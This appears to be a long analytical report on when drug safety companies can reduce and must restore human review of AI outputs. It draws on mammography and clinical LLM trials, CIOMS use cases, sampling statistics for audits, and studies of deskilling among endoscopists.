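Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results, on cancers that screening had missed, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of missed cancers.

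| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

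With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved, because some of them might never have harmed the woman. The final results therefore focused on interval cancers, many of which are aggressive. Doctors diagnose these after a normal screening and before the next one is due, or within two years if no further screening is planned.

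There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported reading narrowly met the 20% non-inferiority margin the trial had set, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

The 11 fewer interval cancers can explain at most a small part of the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Radiologists may have found some of the others years before the next screening would have caught them, which could help the patient. Others might never have caused symptoms, which is called overdiagnosis, and treating those does harm. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The higher share of cancers found at screening doesn't show whether patients benefited either, because it includes overdiagnosed cancers.

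MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI, or two for the riskiest examinations, can replace two radiologists without AI. The trial kept a person in every decision and still removed almost half the human work. But it had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

### When AI read mammograms alone

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did include AI alone. Two radiologists and an AI system read the same women's mammograms, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, the three readers together found 269 cancers. One radiologist plus AI found 261 of them, two radiologists found 250, and AI alone found 246. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports that AI alone was non-inferior to the two radiologists, with a confidence interval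 from 7% fewer cancers to 4% more.

In this study, adding a radiologist to the AI increased the number of cancers found by 15, or about 6%. Either reader could flag a woman, so a second reader was almost certain to find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. AI alone would have produced 768 false positives per 100,000 women, compared with 1,382 under normal double reading. Radiologists discussed the flagged cases before recalling anyone, so even "AI alone" describes only the first reading.

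A drug safety company could use the same arrangement by treating a report as serious if either the software or a person labels it serious. The person could not undo the software's correct "serious" labels, whereas people did undo correct answers about the hotel reviews. But the person would have to read every report the software labels non-serious, and staff would have to process the extra false alarms urgently.

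A newer Spanish study went further and let AI clear low-risk mammograms by itself. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that, in this prospective study of 31,301 women, the approach found more cancers and spared radiologists from reading two-thirds of the examinations. It will be important to know how many cancers later appear among the women whose mammograms nobody read.

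In these mammography trials, researchers can count who was right because a biopsy or a later diagnosis eventually settles most cases. That is harder in causality assessment, where there may never be a definite answer to compare with.

### Doctors with language models

Trials of doctors using language models resemble drug safety work more closely, because the doctor reads a written case and weighs several explanations. But two of the newer randomised trials, the automation bias studies with ChatGPT-5.1 and ChatGPT-4o, gave every doctor AI advice, so they can't show how doctors would have done without it.

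In the 2026 dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians got 521 of 736 answers right (71%) on their own and 608 (83%) after seeing the answers of a system built on Llama 4 Scout. This comparison was not between randomly assigned groups. Some of the improvement could also come from having a second look at the question, because no group did so without AI.

A randomised Stanford trial published in 2025 tested GPT-4 on decisions about managing patients, such as choosing a treatment plan. *When Humans Add Negative Value* (Nielsen, 2025) reports that GPT-4 alone did better than doctors who had only internet resources, and that doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. In this trial, keeping a doctor in charge gave results that were not noticeably better or worse than the AI's own.

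An earlier trial, published in 2024, tested GPT-4 on diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives scores of 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the doctors than the 16-point gap suggests. The researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own, so some of the gap may come from differences in prompting. The written cases also contained all the facts, already organised, whereas a practising doctor first has to get them from the patient.

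These last two trials used a model that OpenAI released in March 2023 and has since replaced several times. Newer models do better on many written tests, so companies increasingly have to ask what their physicians can add to the software. The Stanford result suggests that physicians can at least keep up with a strong model if they take its advice seriously. But if they do this by accepting nearly everything, the company is paying them only to sign off on the model's output.

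### The argument that people now make results worse

Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in how people use software, concludes from such results that companies should stop keeping a human in the loop, or do so far less, because people already make AI less accurate on many analytical tasks. He thinks people should still choose which tasks to start, but that the value of their judgement during the task is falling fast.

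Nielsen uses chess to illustrate how human control can stop improving results. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for some years afterwards a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Software is now so much better that a grandmaster who overrules it usually makes a worse move. Nielsen expects the same change in other fields, first for people of average skill and later for most experts.

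He also thinks a business will rightly automate if AI alone is correct 95% of the time and a person with AI is correct 96% of the time but needs half an hour per case. In drug safety, whether automating is right would depend on which cases make up the extra percentage point, because they could all involve the same new reaction.

Nielsen's essay is an opinion piece that overstates some of the evidence. He presents GPT-4's 92% in the diagnosis trial as the share of cases it solved, but it was a score for diagnostic reasoning. His main claim about analytical tasks matches the meta-analysis if limited to tasks where AI is already better than the people involved.

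RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, makes a different argument for removing people from direct control. Its example is surgical robots for the eye, which may have to act faster and more precisely than a surgeon can. A surgeon who intervenes halfway may not know exactly what the robot is doing or what its sensors have detected, so the intervention itself could be dangerous. The chapter suggests that people instead supervise such a robot continuously and regularly review its results for individual patients and groups of patients.

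No trial supports this design argument, but it is plausible because the surgeon has very little time to understand the situation. A physician assessing a case report, by contrast, can stop, reread the letter and phone the hospital, and the report will not change in the meantime. The robot example therefore gives little reason to take people out of drug safety decisions, but the suggestion to review groups of results applies well to errors that look harmless individually.

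### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the experiments tested narrow tasks. About 85% of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Usually the person and the AI each made a complete decision about the same case, so the person could add little except a second opinion. But an assessor who can ask the reporting doctor for a missing test result can add information the software lacks.

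The participants may also have been less skilled or less motivated than professionals. In the newer analysis, people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than others. But the diagnosis trial tested practising doctors, who also failed to make good use of the AI. The reply is convincing for work where people can obtain more information than the software has, but weaker for tasks such as coding, where both have exactly the same information.

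A more serious reply concerns rare errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very costly mistakes, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose that in 10,000 reports, AI alone makes 200 errors, of which 5 are dangerous, and a person with AI makes 300, of which 1 is dangerous. If an ordinary error counts as 1 unit of harm and a dangerous one as C, the person is the better choice when:

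299 + C < 195 + 5C

Keeping a person in control gives better results if a dangerous error does more than 26 times the harm of an ordinary one, which is easy to imagine when the error hides a new reaction. The AI would do better in an experiment that compared only average results.

But the calculation assumes that the person prevents four of the five dangerous errors, which none of the experiments shows. An experiment in which each participant judges 50 cases will rarely include an error that occurs once in thousands of cases. Afroogh and colleagues also recommend keeping people in high-risk tasks for this reason, but they offer a framework and no new measurements. Research on automation bias and on how people miss rare events gives some reason to doubt that a reviewer would catch these errors. The reply shows that average accuracy can't answer the question, but not that people would do better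 on the rare errors.

The third reply is that somebody must be responsible for the decision. Where the law requires a person to decide, AI alone is not an option, so the comparison that matters is between people with and without AI. The meta-analyses support using AI then, since people did better with it on average. The reply is weaker where the law leaves the choice open, because someone can be responsible for the system without deciding every case.

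### What drug safety studies have tested

No published drug safety study seems to have compared the accuracy of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The GPT-4 trial of data entry compared only how long the work took, the pharmacy students who named suspect drugs could not use AI, and tests of causality assessment have mostly compared AI's answers with experts' answers. CIOMS calls the experience so far limited, and its rule on full human control is based mainly on reasoning and evidence from other fields.

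A company could run the missing test at moderate cost. It could run the software on 1,000 reports that have independent reference answers. One assessor would then judge each report without AI, another would see the AI's answer from the start, and a third would answer first and then see the AI's answer. The company would have to distribute the reports at random so that the best assessors did not all end up in the same group. If each assessor spent ten minutes per report, the three groups would need 500 hours in total.

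The third group matters because hardly any of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tested full control in the sense of a person reaching an answer without the AI. If this group did no better than the second, the company would have little reason to pay for the extra work. If it did worse than the software alone, the company would have to check what the assessors were changing and whether their changes at least prevented the most harmful errors.

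With 1,000 reports, the company could measure an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. An error that occurs once in 10,000 reports would have only a 10% chance of appearing in the test. To learn whether people catch such errors, the company would have to plant them or count them for years in its daily work.

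## When may the manual step be reduced, and when must it return?

A company can reduce a manual step when the reason for it no longer applies. If the software performed worse than the staff, the company needs evidence that it now performs as well. If the medicine was new, correct results on older medicines are little help, and the company has to wait until doctors know more about the new one. If reports were ambiguous because they lacked dates, the company needs reports that include them, because better software won't supply the missing dates.

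### From full review to samples

CIOMS suggests that people start by reviewing a high percentage of the outputs after launch. The company sets its performance indicators and acceptance criteria in advance, taking human performance into account. If the software meets the criteria in routine use and experts who examine samples agree, the company can gradually reduce the frequency, number or depth of the checks.

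Staff who code adverse events might at first compare every code the software proposes with the whole letter. After some months, they might still check every death and every report on a new medicine, but only one in five of the others. Later, they might check a monthly sample and read only the sentence from which the software took the event. Reading only that sentence saves time but can hide errors, because a doctor may correct the diagnosis further down the letter.

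CIOMS doesn't specify how long each stage should last or how good the results must be, but it wants companies to document their criteria for both reducing the checks and increasing them again. It is best to write these down before launch, because a company that has already moved its reviewers to other work has a reason to interpret the results favorably.

The figures from the deferral example give one possible criterion. If a review counts as 5 units and a missed serious event as 1,000, reviewing every output is worthwhile as long as the reviewers catch more than one such error per 200 outputs. Below that rate, full review takes more effort than the errors it catches justify, but the company still needs to review samples to find out whether the rate has risen.

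### The translation assistant

In use case C of the CIOMS report, a drug company used a contractor with hubs in Europe and Asia to take in case reports from 32 countries in 16 languages. Translation into English accounted for about half the effort of processing foreign-language reports, so the company asked the contractor to automate it. They launched an AI translation assistant in 2021, and a human translator has checked every translation since. The system stores the translators' edits, and the team regularly uses them to train the model further.

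A pilot with Portuguese reports cut the translation work by about 30%, and the team then added Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. Fewer than 10% of outputs now need correction. The team is considering checking only a sample of the outputs, with a sample size that depends on the language. The drug company also checks a sample of the finished cases, but if the contractor stopped its full check, most translations would enter the database without anyone having compared them with the originals.

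The claim that the assistant matches people is based on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a machine's translation resembles reference translations. Within six months the assistant reached 0.6, which use case C equates with the quality of a human translator. In its usual form, the score is:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. The length penalty lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference.

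Suppose the reference is "the patient did not develop jaundice after the second dose". If the software leaves out "not", the four shares are 9/9, 7/8, 5/7 and 3/6, the penalty is 0.89, and the score is 0.67. This is above the 0.6 mark, although the translation reports a case of jaundice that never happened. "The patient had no jaundice following the second dose" is correct but scores zero, because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Testers normally calculate BLEU over many sentences, which evens out such extremes, but the combined score can't show how many sentences have the wrong meaning.

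CIOMS's own chapter on validity classes BLEU as a measure of text overlap and calls human evaluation the gold standard. A score of 0.6 also can't represent human-quality translation in general, because scores vary with the language, the type of text and the number of reference translations. The BLEU score therefore doesn't justify reducing the manual check.

The correction rate is more informative, because it comes from people who read the translations, but it combines changes of style with changes of meaning. Suppose the team handles 10,000 translations a year, translators correct 9% of them, and one correction in ten changes the meaning. Full review fixes 90 serious mistranslations a year. If translators read only a random 5% of the translations, they would find four or five of these, and about 85 would stay in the database. If only one correction in a hundred changes the meaning, fewer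 than nine would stay, which the company might accept.

The correction rate also leaves out the errors that translators overlook. After years of mostly good output they may read less carefully, so a falling rate could mean better software or weaker checking. To find out which, the team could have other translators translate a few hundred reports per language without seeing the machine's version, then have experts compare both versions with the original. This would also show how often human translators make serious mistakes, and so whether the assistant matches them.

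Until the team has such figures, checking reports less thoroughly would be safer than checking fewer of them. Translators could stop polishing the style but still check the drugs, doses, dates, events and negations in every report.

### The duplicate detector

In use case B, full review was never possible because the regulator had more than 28 million old reports and received about 8,000 new ones a day. CIOMS doesn't name the regulator, but the study it cites is about the FDA's database. The regulator and an academic partner built software that discards pairs of reports with too little in common. It then compares the remaining pairs, including their free text, and links those that score above a threshold into groups. In each group it picks the most representative report and marks the others as duplicates, so that the statistical search for signals can leave them out.

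An early version of the duplicate-detection software found 77% of the known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biological medicines. Nearly all the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. The developers refined it until its F1 score exceeded 0.9 in some tests on drug reports. Medical reviewers then labelled the duplicates in a set of 2,300 reports to help validate the finished software, which outperformed the regulator's existing methods. By 30 July 2025, it had screened more than 30 million reports.

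CIOMS acknowledges that people can't review and confirm this output and that the regulator has no solid quality assurance plan yet. The regulator does intend to run periodic audits. Medical reviewers also see part of the output when they study a series of cases about a possible risk, and they can then inspect the groups and choose a different representative report. According to use case B, this eliminates any risk to that kind of analysis.

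That seems too optimistic, because reviewers usually study a series of cases after something has drawn attention to them, and wrongly marking cases as duplicates can hide a signal before then. The developers have not yet investigated how removing duplicates affects the search for signals.

The groups that reviewers correct are still useful evidence, and they require no extra work from the regulator. But they mostly concern medicines already under suspicion, so an audit also needs groups drawn at random.

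### How many outputs to check

If people check 300 random outputs and find no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the 300 past signals. At 8,000 outputs a day, that still allows up to 80 errors a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or 8 errors a day, requires about 3,000 checks that find no errors. If the checkers find one error in the 3,000, the rate could be as high as 0.16%, and they need about 4,700 checks in total, with no second error, to get back to 0.1%. The calculation assumes they notice every error. If they catch only half, which is possible because people tend to overlook rare errors, the company needs 6,000 checks that find no errors.

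The sample has to come from the outputs whose error rate is being measured. Suppose the duplicate detector marks 400 of the 8,000 daily reports as duplicates. A random sample of 300 from all the reports would include only about 15 marked ones, too few to show how often the software marks a report wrongly. If the regulator drew all 300 from the marked reports and found no mistakes, it could estimate that at most about 1% of the marks are wrong, or 4 a day. To measure missed duplicates, it would need pairs of reports already known to be duplicates, as in the VigiBase test.

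The translation team would need 3,000 clean checks in each of its six languages, or 18,000 in all, to establish the 0.1% limit separately for each. A language with 1,000 reports a year would need three years of full review to reach 3,000. The team could reasonably keep checking every report in that language, since there are so few.

A company can also mislead itself by sampling until it gets the result it wants. Software with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of showing no errors in a sample of 300. If the company takes a new sample every month and relaxes the checks after the first one without errors, it has a 45% chance of relaxing them within a year. It should decide beforehand which sample counts, or add all the samples together.

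Once a company checks only a sample of outputs, the sample size determines how many errors get through before anyone sees one. If staff check 50 of 8,000 outputs a day, each error has a 1 in 160 chance of being in the sample. About 480 errors can occur before staff have a 95% chance of having seen at least one, whether that takes three days or three months. Checking 800 outputs a day would reduce that number to about 30.

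### What brings full review back

The most obvious reason to restore the manual step is a missed target, but a single error may be bad luck. Suppose the company accepts an error rate of 0.1% and its staff check 350 outputs a week. At that rate, they would find two or more errors in about 5% of weeks, but if the rate rose to 2%, they would do so nearly every week. Two or more errors in a week would therefore be a reasonable trigger, with a false alarm about every five months.

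People may only need to review the outputs that an error could affect. CIOMS gives the example of software that fails to recognise some serious cases. People then review every case the software classes as non-serious until they have understood and fixed the problem. They don't need to recheck the cases it classes as serious, because the failure doesn't affect those cases.

The company should also reread old cases, back to the last date it knows the software was working. If the software classes 176 reports a day as non-serious and the company checks its performance monthly, staff may have to reread 20 working days of reports, or 3,520. At five minutes each, this would take 293 hours, compared with 73 if the company checked weekly.

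A change in the incoming reports can make old results irrelevant before anyone finds an error. CIOMS gives the examples of a move from medicines to vaccines, revised medical terminologies and new regulations. If a company starts selling a vaccine, it could return to full review of the vaccine reports and continue sampling the rest. Gradual changes are harder to notice, so the company should track features such as the share of reports from each country.

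Once the model is updated, the 3,000 clean checks apply only to a version the company no longer uses. CIOMS suggests keeping a set of inputs with known outputs and running the model on it after every change. If a new version of the coding software gives different codes for 60 of the last 3,000 reports that staff checked, they need to look only at those 60 to see whether the new version is as good on reports of this kind. This is harder with translation, because a new version may reword every sentence. The assistant in use case C changes each time the team retrains it. The team recalculates BLEU, but this won't reveal new errors of meaning.

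Companies can also plan for updates. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator have described a "predetermined change control plan" for medical devices that use machine learning, and CIOMS thinks the principles might suit drug safety. In such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company could also specify how much human review will follow each kind of change.

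Full review may last until performance meets the acceptance criteria again, or indefinitely. The company can retrain the model on recent or difficult cases. If remedies such as this don't work or cost too much, CIOMS recommends taking the system out of use and considering alternatives.

### Keeping people who can do the work

A company can return to manual work only if it still has enough staff. If it receives 200 reports a day and each takes 50 minutes to process by hand, it needs about 21 people. If it has kept only eight, they can process 77 reports a day, and the backlog grows by 123 a day.

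CIOMS wants companies to include AI in their business continuity plans, especially where it performs critical work, so that they can still meet their obligations if the AI fails. But CIOMS also expects AI to make the drug safety workforce smaller and less experienced, much as offshoring did, which would make such plans harder to carry out. Some tasks can't be handed back to people. Nobody could compare 8,000 new reports a day with 30 million old ones by hand, so if its AI failed, the regulator in use case B would have to return to its older software or leave the duplicates in for a while.

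The remaining staff also have to keep their skills. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists in Poland and 1,443 procedures. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The review treats this as an early signal, because the study was not randomised and other things may have changed between the two periods.

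A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
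| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The difference between the first and last phases was not statistically significant in either group, but the trial can't rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes anything between a fall to roughly 23% and a rise to roughly 31%. A fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had gained many months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

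The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. They also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after doctors began using it. That study ran for three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss there too.

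If a drug safety company's software fails overnight, its staff will be more like the Polish endoscopists, because they will have to work without it at once. They may also have lost more skill, since the endoscopists still carried out every examination themselves, while an assessor who only checks a monthly sample may go for weeks without assessing a case from the beginning. No study seems to have measured this loss of skill in drug safety.

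A company could maintain its staff's skills and test its software with the same work. Staff would process a random 5% of reports without seeing the AI's answers, and someone would then compare their answers with the AI's and settle the differences. With 200 reports a day, that is 10 reports, or a little over eight hours of staff work in total. Collecting 3,000 checks at this rate would take more than a year, so a company that wants the 0.1% limit sooner has to start with a larger share. Nobody knows how much practice an assessor needs, but these reports would show the company whether unassisted accuracy was falling. It could then increase the share before it needed the staff to take over.
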